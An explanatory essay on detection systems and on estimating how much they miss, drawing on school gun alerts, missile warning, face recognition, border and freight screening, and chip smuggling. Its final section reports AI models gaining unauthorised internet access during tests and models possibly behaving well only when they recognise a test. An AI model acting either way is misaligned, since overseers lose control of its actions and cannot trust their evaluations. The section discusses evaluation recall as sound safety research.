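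Maryland's inspector general for education found that the system had not shown bias and recommended more training, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector general also found that Allen's hand movement, rather than the crisp packet, had looked like a threat. This detail is useful to the developer because the school system describes Omnilert's alerts as based on objects, not individuals.

The detector's mistake was ordinary. If each of the 7,000 cameras produced one false alert a year, staff would have to cancel about 19 a day, and they cancelled this one in only two minutes. The system failed because alerts could also reach the police without going through the reviewers. Other administrators and staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness", and any of them can pass an alert to the police. If police responded to just 1% of those 7,000 false alerts after staff had cancelled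 them, they would make 70 needless visits to schools a year.

Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, said there are usually "multiple failure points" when something goes badly wrong, The Baltimore Banner reported. Here the principal, the school's officer and the precinct each could have checked whether the alert was still active.

The school system decided to retrain its staff, according to AFRO. Training should help, but it relies on everyone who receives an alert remembering the procedure while they believe a student may have a gun. It would be safer to send alerts only to the reviewers until they have made a decision, and to send every cancellation to police dispatchers too. Waiting for the review would delay alerts by a minute or two in a real emergency. If a principal needs that time to lock the doors, the system could send them an alert clearly marked as unreviewed,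 since locking the doors for a few minutes does little harm.

### Missile warning, where a false alarm could start a war

Early-warning systems look for nuclear missiles in flight. A missed attack would be catastrophic, but so would a false alarm if a government responded by launching its own missiles, because the launch would start the war the system exists to prevent. If the two errors are equally bad, a government should launch only if the probability of a real attack is above one half. Real attacks are so rare that the probability is still far below one half after a single alarm.

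The United States looks for confirmation of a missile attack from two kinds of sensor, a principle called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines soon after launch, and ground radars later detect the missile in flight. This is a 2-of-2 rule, so the second channel improves precision instead of recall.

Suppose a real attack happens once in 1,000 years on average, and each of two kinds of sensor detects 95% of attacks but also produces one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. An alarm from one sensor then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If the sensors' errors are independent, two false alarms will overlap only about once in 26,000 years, so when both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 96%. Requiring both alarms lowers recall from 95% to about 90%.

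A common cause would undo most of this benefit. If 1 in 100 false alarms came from a fault that affected both kinds of sensor, the two would falsely report the same attack about once a century. The chance that a joint alarm was real would fall from 96% to about 8%.

Such a fault can lie outside the sensors. On 9 November 1979, data simulating a massive Soviet attack got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The screens showed an attack that no sensor had detected, so agreement between sources on those screens would not have been evidence of a real attack. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites and found no sign of missiles. In the meantime, fighter aircraft had taken off. Commanders could reverse this precaution, so they could order it on much weaker evidence than a missile launch would require.

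On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a missile alarm from only one kind of sensor. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered satellite warnings of five American missiles. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Ground radars never confirmed the launches.

Waiting for a second sensor takes several minutes, and an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. A government that expects to lose its missiles on the ground may be tempted to act on the first alarm. Missiles on submarines reduce this temptation because they would probably survive an attack, so the government could still retaliate. Because missing a warning is then less harmful, an attack must be more probable to justify a launch. For other operators too, when acting on a false alarm would be disastrous, making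 misses easier to survive may be more useful than adding another sensor.

### The objection from rights

The cost rule adds up harms to different people, which many critics reject. A person the system wrongly flags did not choose to be harmed for everyone else's safety. They argue that the state may not point guns at an innocent teenager, however much harm that would prevent, just as a court may not convict an innocent person to deter others.

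The burden also falls unequally, because systems monitor some neighbourhoods more heavily than others and detectors may work less well for some groups. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, tested algorithms that judge whether two photographs show the same face. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. When error rates differ that much, a single threshold protects some groups from false matches far less than others.

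Defenders of detection can reply that the victims of a missed attack did not choose their losses either. They can also argue that the objection has little force against a brief review that the flagged person never notices, and that higher thresholds for harsher steps limit those steps to people against whom the evidence is strong. An operator can also compensate those it harms by mistake and offer them a quick appeal. This is a good answer for a second look at a crate, but a much weaker one for an arrest, because it depends on the later thresholds being as strict in practice as they are on paper.

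In January 2020, Detroit's limits on what a flag could trigger were not strict enough. Face-recognition software had matched a poor image from a shop's security video to an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. Police then showed a set of photographs, including his, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft, and she picked Williams. Police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from the shop, and held him for about 30 hours.

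The contractor's choice mostly repeated the software's match, but the police counted the two as independent evidence. The software looks for people who resemble the person in the video, so anyone it selects will probably also look right to someone who has watched that video.

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. Officers now need independent evidence linking the person to the crime.

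Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, bars operators from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are some of the users who can do the most harm. Detroit's rule better addresses the mistake in Williams's case, because the same resemblance can easily fool two people who compare the same two photographs.

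Neither rule reduces the harm of watching everyone, because a system has to watch people before it can flag any of them. That harm is the same at every threshold, so the operator has to weigh it when deciding whether to run the system at all. If a missed shipment does harm equal to the cost of 750 reviews, letting all 100 illicit shipments through would do harm equal to 75,000 reviews a year. One channel with the best threshold reduces the total to about 24,000, a saving of about 51,000. Across 1,000,000 shipments, that is about a twentieth of a review per shipment, or $2.50 at $50 a review. If the average shipper's loss of privacy is worth more than that, the service does more harm than good at any threshold.

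Most shippers would probably not pay $2.50 to keep a crate from being scanned. People may value the privacy of their conversations at far more than that, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. Some users with violent thoughts may also stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could report them to the police. They would then lose a possible source of help, and OpenAI would lose the evidence its detector needs.

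## Estimating how much the system still misses

The freight service calculations so far assume that 100 illicit shipments pass through each year, but a real service would not know that number. It can measure precision directly, because its reviewers check all 5,070 flags at the strict setting and find 70 illicit shipments. Recall is 70 divided by the total number of illicit shipments, including those nobody checked. Recall is 70% if that total is 100 and 7% if it is 1,000, and the service's records would look the same in both cases.

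Different ways of estimating the total can give very different answers. According to a news story carried by KPBS (2016), a Californian public broadcaster, an internal US Department of Homeland Security report estimated that 54% of people who crossed the Mexican border illegally between official crossings in the 2015 fiscal year were caught. The department had publicly cited 81%, using another way of counting.

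### Inspecting a random sample of unflagged items

The most direct method is to inspect some unflagged items at random and scale up the result. At the strict setting, about 995,000 shipments go unflagged, and 30 of them are illicit. If the service inspects a share s of the unflagged shipments at random, the chance of finding none of the 30 is about (1 − s)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% only when s reaches 9.5%, or about 95,000 inspections.

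Finding one or two illicit shipments would still leave recall very uncertain. If the service inspected 100,000 unflagged shipments and found 3 illicit ones, the 95% confidence interval for the total number missed would be about 7 to 85, so recall could be between 45% and 91%.

The inspections also have to be better than the detector. A second look at the X-ray cannot reveal goods that look lawful on any X-ray, so inspectors have to open the container. If opening one container costs as much as 30 reviews, opening 95,000 costs as much as 2.85 million reviews. If each of the 100 illicit shipments would do harm equal to the cost of 750 reviews, opening the containers would cost 38 times the total harm from those shipments.

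Sampling more heavily near the threshold takes far fewer inspections to find a missed shipment. Of the 30 missed shipments, 20 score between the loose and strict thresholds, along with about 15,000 lawful ones, and 2,100 random inspections in that band have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20. The other 10 are scattered among about 980,000 shipments with lower scores. A sample from the band provides no information about these 10, which are the misses the service knows least about.

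*Customs and INS*, a review by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two programmes at official crossings in which US border agencies compared the violations found in targeted inspections with those found in random samples. Inspectors did not always search thoroughly enough or follow the rules for choosing whom to inspect, so the results may have been unreliable. Hurried searches of the random sample miss violations, which makes the targeting look better than it is.

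A quarter of a century later, the agencies still lack a good estimate. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the random examination programme's sample is too small to estimate how many people enter unlawfully through official crossings. The programme is not running in the 2026 fiscal year, and officials do not know when it will resume.

### What a legal search leaves behind

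Sampling works much better when relevant items are common, as they are when lawyers search a company's files for documents that bear on a lawsuit. Suppose 100,000 of 1,000,000 documents are relevant, and a search finds 80,000 of them along with 20,000 irrelevant ones. About 1 in 45 of the remaining documents is relevant, so a random sample of 2,000 of them would contain about 44 relevant ones, enough to place recall between roughly 75% and 85%.

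Without such a check, even experts can badly overestimate recall. Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, recounts a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers directed keyword searches until they believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, when they had actually found 20%.

Roitblat interprets that study more optimistically. The lawyers may have been satisfied because they had found all the relevant information, even though they had missed most of the documents containing it. This is possible because several documents often record the same fact. He tested the idea on about 12 million web pages sorted into 64 topics, shuffling them 2,000 times and counting how many pages it took to cover every topic. In 95% of the shuffles, the first 18.4% of the pages covered them all.

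He also calculates that at 50% recall there is less than a 5% chance that the missed documents contain a new topic. He considers a topic just common enough to have a 95% chance of appearing among the documents found. At 50% recall, as many documents are missed as found, so the topic also has a 95% chance of appearing among the missed documents. The chance that it appears only among the missed documents is 5% × 95%, or 4.75%.

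That figure does not hold for rarer facts. If a search finds a random half of the relevant documents, a fact that appears in only one of them has a 50% chance of being missed. The chance falls to 25% if two documents contain the fact, and below 5% if five do. The web-page test could not reveal this weakness because even its rarest topic appeared on about 17 pages, whereas the decisive fact in a lawsuit may be in a single email.

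The misses also have to be unrelated to the topic. Roitblat mentions a bribery case in which "chocolates" was a code word for bribes, although he sets aside the problem of recognising such codes. A search that did not account for the code could miss every document on the subject, however many there were.

Moderate recall is harder to excuse for freight because any crates of guns the system misses are still dangerous, even though finding one may reveal who sent the others.

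### Comparing what two channels find

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* explains how the same method can estimate the size of hidden human populations, such as homeless people. A service with two channels can use it to estimate how many illicit shipments both channels missed.

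Suppose the scanner and the records check each catch 70 illicit shipments, and 49 of these appear on both lists. The records check caught 49 of the scanner's 70, or 70%. If it catches the same share of all illicit shipments, its own 70 catches must be 70% of the total, which is therefore 100. The general formula is

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each channel caught and m is the number that both caught. The two channels found 91 different shipments, so the estimate implies that 9 got past both.

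The method assumes that the records check is no more likely to catch shipments the scanner caught than those the scanner missed. The table shows what happens when this assumption is false. Every row has 100 illicit shipments and 70% recall for each channel.

| Relation between the channels | Caught by both | Caught by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
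| Independent | 49 | 91 | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| Tend to catch the same shipments | 58 | 82 | 84 | 2 or 3 | 18 |
| Tend to catch different shipments | 42 | 98 | 117 | 19 | 2 |

If the channels tend to catch the same shipments, the number of misses doubles but the estimated number falls by almost three-quarters. The service would take the large overlap as evidence that both channels have high recall and almost nothing is left to find, when in fact both are catching the easy shipments. Chance adds uncertainty even when the channels are independent. The estimate of 100 then has a standard error of about 4, so the true number of misses could easily be 2 or 17.

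A third channel helps because statisticians can then use the overlaps to estimate how strongly each pair of channels is related. They still cannot use the overlaps to count shipments that are invisible to all three. In the earlier example where a tenth of each channel's misses had a shared cause, three channels missed about 5 illicit shipments. Three of those were invisible to every channel, so the best estimate from the overlaps would be about 2 missed shipments.

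### Counting people who cross a border unseen

US researchers have applied capture-recapture to illegal border crossings. Border agents take fingerprints, so they can tell when they catch the same person twice, and the second arrest serves as the recapture. The simplest version assumes that everyone who is caught keeps trying until they get in, with the same chance of arrest each time. The share of arrested people who are arrested again then equals the chance of arrest.

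The National Academies' *Administrative Data on Undocumented Migration Across U.S. Borders* objects that arrest records give only the product of two probabilities, the chance that someone who is caught tries again and the chance that agents catch them when they do. Suppose agents catch 1,000 people on a first attempt and 350 of them on a second. If everyone tried again, the chance of arrest was 35%, and about 2,900 people eventually got in. If only 70% tried again, the chance of arrest was 50%, and about 1,500 got in. Surveys of migrants show that some give up, and the share giving up had been rising.

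Egan points out in *Missed Detections*, a Rutgers University project for the border agencies, that the simple version also assumes people who have been caught once are no easier to catch than anyone else. Survey figures in the National Academies' study cast doubt on this assumption. Among migrants first caught in 2009, about 23% reported a second arrest in the same series of attempts, and about 30% of those reported a third. Some crossers must be easier to catch than others, or more determined to keep trying. If the people caught repeatedly are easier to catch, the method overestimates the chance of arrest and underestimates the number who get in. Ignoring those who give up has the opposite effect, but the two errors may not cancel out.

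Later models correct for people who give up. IDA (2015), a research institute that works for the US government, used survey data to estimate how many do. According to GAO, nobody carried out the survey this correction depends on in 2021 or 2022, so DHS instead counted the crossers whom agents saw or whose footprints and other traces they found. This count leaves out anyone agents neither saw nor found traces of, so it tends to make enforcement look more effective. An opinion article in The Hill reports that the estimated share caught in fiscal year 2017 was 65.4% using the model and 74.5% using the count based on observations.

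US Customs and Border Protection has been developing a different model, which simulates how border agents, sensors and migrants interact. It needs no assumption about whether people try to cross again. Based on other data, DHS statisticians thought its estimate of people seen crossing but not caught was too high. GAO notes that nobody can fully check either model's estimate of undetected entries against observations.

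### Planting test items

A service can avoid guessing the total by sending its own illicit shipments through the system and counting how many are caught. Security specialists call this red teaming, and ecologists call it plant-capture. If the service plants 200 shipments and the system catches 140, recall on shipments of that kind is probably between 63% and 76%. That range is far narrower than 100,000 random inspections would give. If the reviewers cannot tell which shipments are tests, the result also includes their mistakes, so it measures end-to-end recall.

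In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover DHS investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints at American airports in 67 of 70 tests. The screeners' recall in these tests was about 4%. Allowing for the small number of tests, their true recall was probably no higher than 12%.

The 96% miss rate in these tests comes from investigators who knew how checkpoints work and hid weapons carefully, which made them much harder to catch. Screeners find thousands of guns a year, many in the bags of travellers who say they forgot the guns were there. The tests therefore don't show that 96% of all guns in passengers' luggage get through, and the result is more relevant to skilled attackers with knowledge similar to the investigators'.

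Planted items can also be too easy to detect. A records check may flag a fake exporter because it has no trading history, while real smugglers often use established firms. Testers may reuse the same few dummy weapons until reviewers recognise them, or staff may warn each other that a test is under way. Testers can plant only what they have thought of, so a system with a perfect score may still miss smuggling methods that nobody has tested.

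The service should therefore plant several kinds of item and report recall for each kind, because an average would depend on how many of each the testers chose. The pattern of failures across many tests is also more useful than any single failure. In 2019, GAO recommended that US Customs and Border Protection regularly analyse its covert test findings as a whole, according to FreightWaves' *GAO critical of “outdated” inspection practices at U.S. ports*.

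### Estimating one total from two kinds of evidence

When nobody can sample the missed items, match them across lists or plant test items, an analyst can still estimate the total from separate kinds of evidence and check whether the results agree. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses this approach to estimate how many advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in violation of US export controls. It measures the total in H100-equivalents, the unit used earlier for hidden data centres.

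Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a reseller. Epoch AI therefore made one estimate of smuggling from diversion and another from resale.

| | Diversion | Resale |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Indictments and news reports alleging that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing | News reports on how many sellers there are in China and how much each sells |
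| Main assumption about what is missing | Investigators and journalists detect about 25% of diversion | About 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers that reporters could find |
| Median estimate to the end of 2025 | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90% range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

The diversion estimate also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. Combining the two gave a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

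The detection rate in the diversion estimate is a form of recall, and Epoch AI had to assume it. The group chose 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. An eightfold difference in recall means an eightfold difference in the total. The resale estimate provides a rough check on this assumption. If 700,000 is the true total, the detection rate was about 19%, which is well within the range. The resale evidence is therefore consistent with the assumption but doesn't confirm it, because two estimates with such wide ranges were almost certain to overlap.

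The evidence in the two columns is also not fully independent. Five cases appear in both Epoch AI's list of diversions and its list of resales. Journalists supplied much of the evidence for both, so both could miss a smuggler who avoided publicity and arranged deliveries directly to the user. Averaging the estimates produced a narrower range than either had alone, which is justified only if their errors are unrelated.

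Agreement with earlier work has the same limitation. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and for their usual sales from the CNAS model.

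Even so, the publicly alleged cases alone come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI thinks the true total is almost certainly higher. A policymaker can act on that lower limit without knowing whether the total is 500,000 or 1.5 million.

### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

In conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, the operator picks the highest acceptable miss rate, and the method uses known relevant items to find a threshold that meets it. The scores do not need to follow a bell curve or be calibrated.

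Suppose the service has n known illicit shipments and wants to miss no more than a share α of future ones. It chooses the highest threshold at which

(known shipments missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 known shipments and a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss at most 19 of them. If the next illicit shipment resembles the known ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 201. The detector misses it only if its score is among the 20 lowest, and the chance of that is 20 in 201, or just under 10%.

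The formula also gives the number of known cases needed for a strict limit. With a limit of 1%, the service needs at least 99, and with exactly 99 it must set the threshold low enough to flag every one. The guarantee does not cover false alarms. For the freight detector, a 10% limit leads to roughly the loose setting, which produces 20,000 false alarms a year.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of known cases the service might have collected. With a particular set of 200, the true miss rate could easily be 13%. An operator who needs more certainty has to use a stricter limit or collect more cases.

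A more serious weakness is the assumption that future shipments resemble the known ones. If the detector itself caught the known shipments, the guarantee covers only shipments like those, not the kinds the detector misses. The guarantee also stops holding when smugglers adapt. Suppose a fifth of them switch to a new kind of packing that the detector misses 60% of the time, while it still misses 10% of the rest. The overall miss rate doubles to 20%, even though the threshold is unchanged and the original calculation was correct.

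Statisticians can correct for some changes by giving more weight to the known cases that have become more common. This works if more smugglers start using a familiar route, but not if they adopt a new method of concealment, because the service has no known cases of it to reweight. Until the service finds some and recalibrates, the guaranteed limit describes only the detector's past performance.

### What a low number of detections means

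If a service finds few illicit shipments, there may be little smuggling, or its recall may be poor. Suppose it finds none all year. If recall is known to be 70%, the chance of missing all of three shipments is under 3%, so there were probably no more than two. If recall is only 5%, there could have been 50.

The same reasoning applies to a search for a single hidden fault. If the search raises no false alarms, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the fault exists by 1 − recall. If the chance of a fault was 20% beforehand, a clean result lowers it to about 2% when recall is 90%, but only to about 18% when recall is 10%.

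AI companies face this problem when they look for dangerous behaviour in their own models. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that in August the company found a fourth case, from January, that an earlier review had missed. The earlier review's recall for such cases was therefore at most 75%. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find the four cases (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*), but the scan may also have missed some.

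In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed, partly because its assessments did not find any. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, every assessment that relies on such tests would have lower recall.

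METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models.

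Researchers could also estimate the miss rate by training some models to have a hidden flaw and measuring how often evaluators who don't know about it find it. A low detection rate would show that a clean assessment means little. A high rate would be encouraging but less conclusive, because planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in training.
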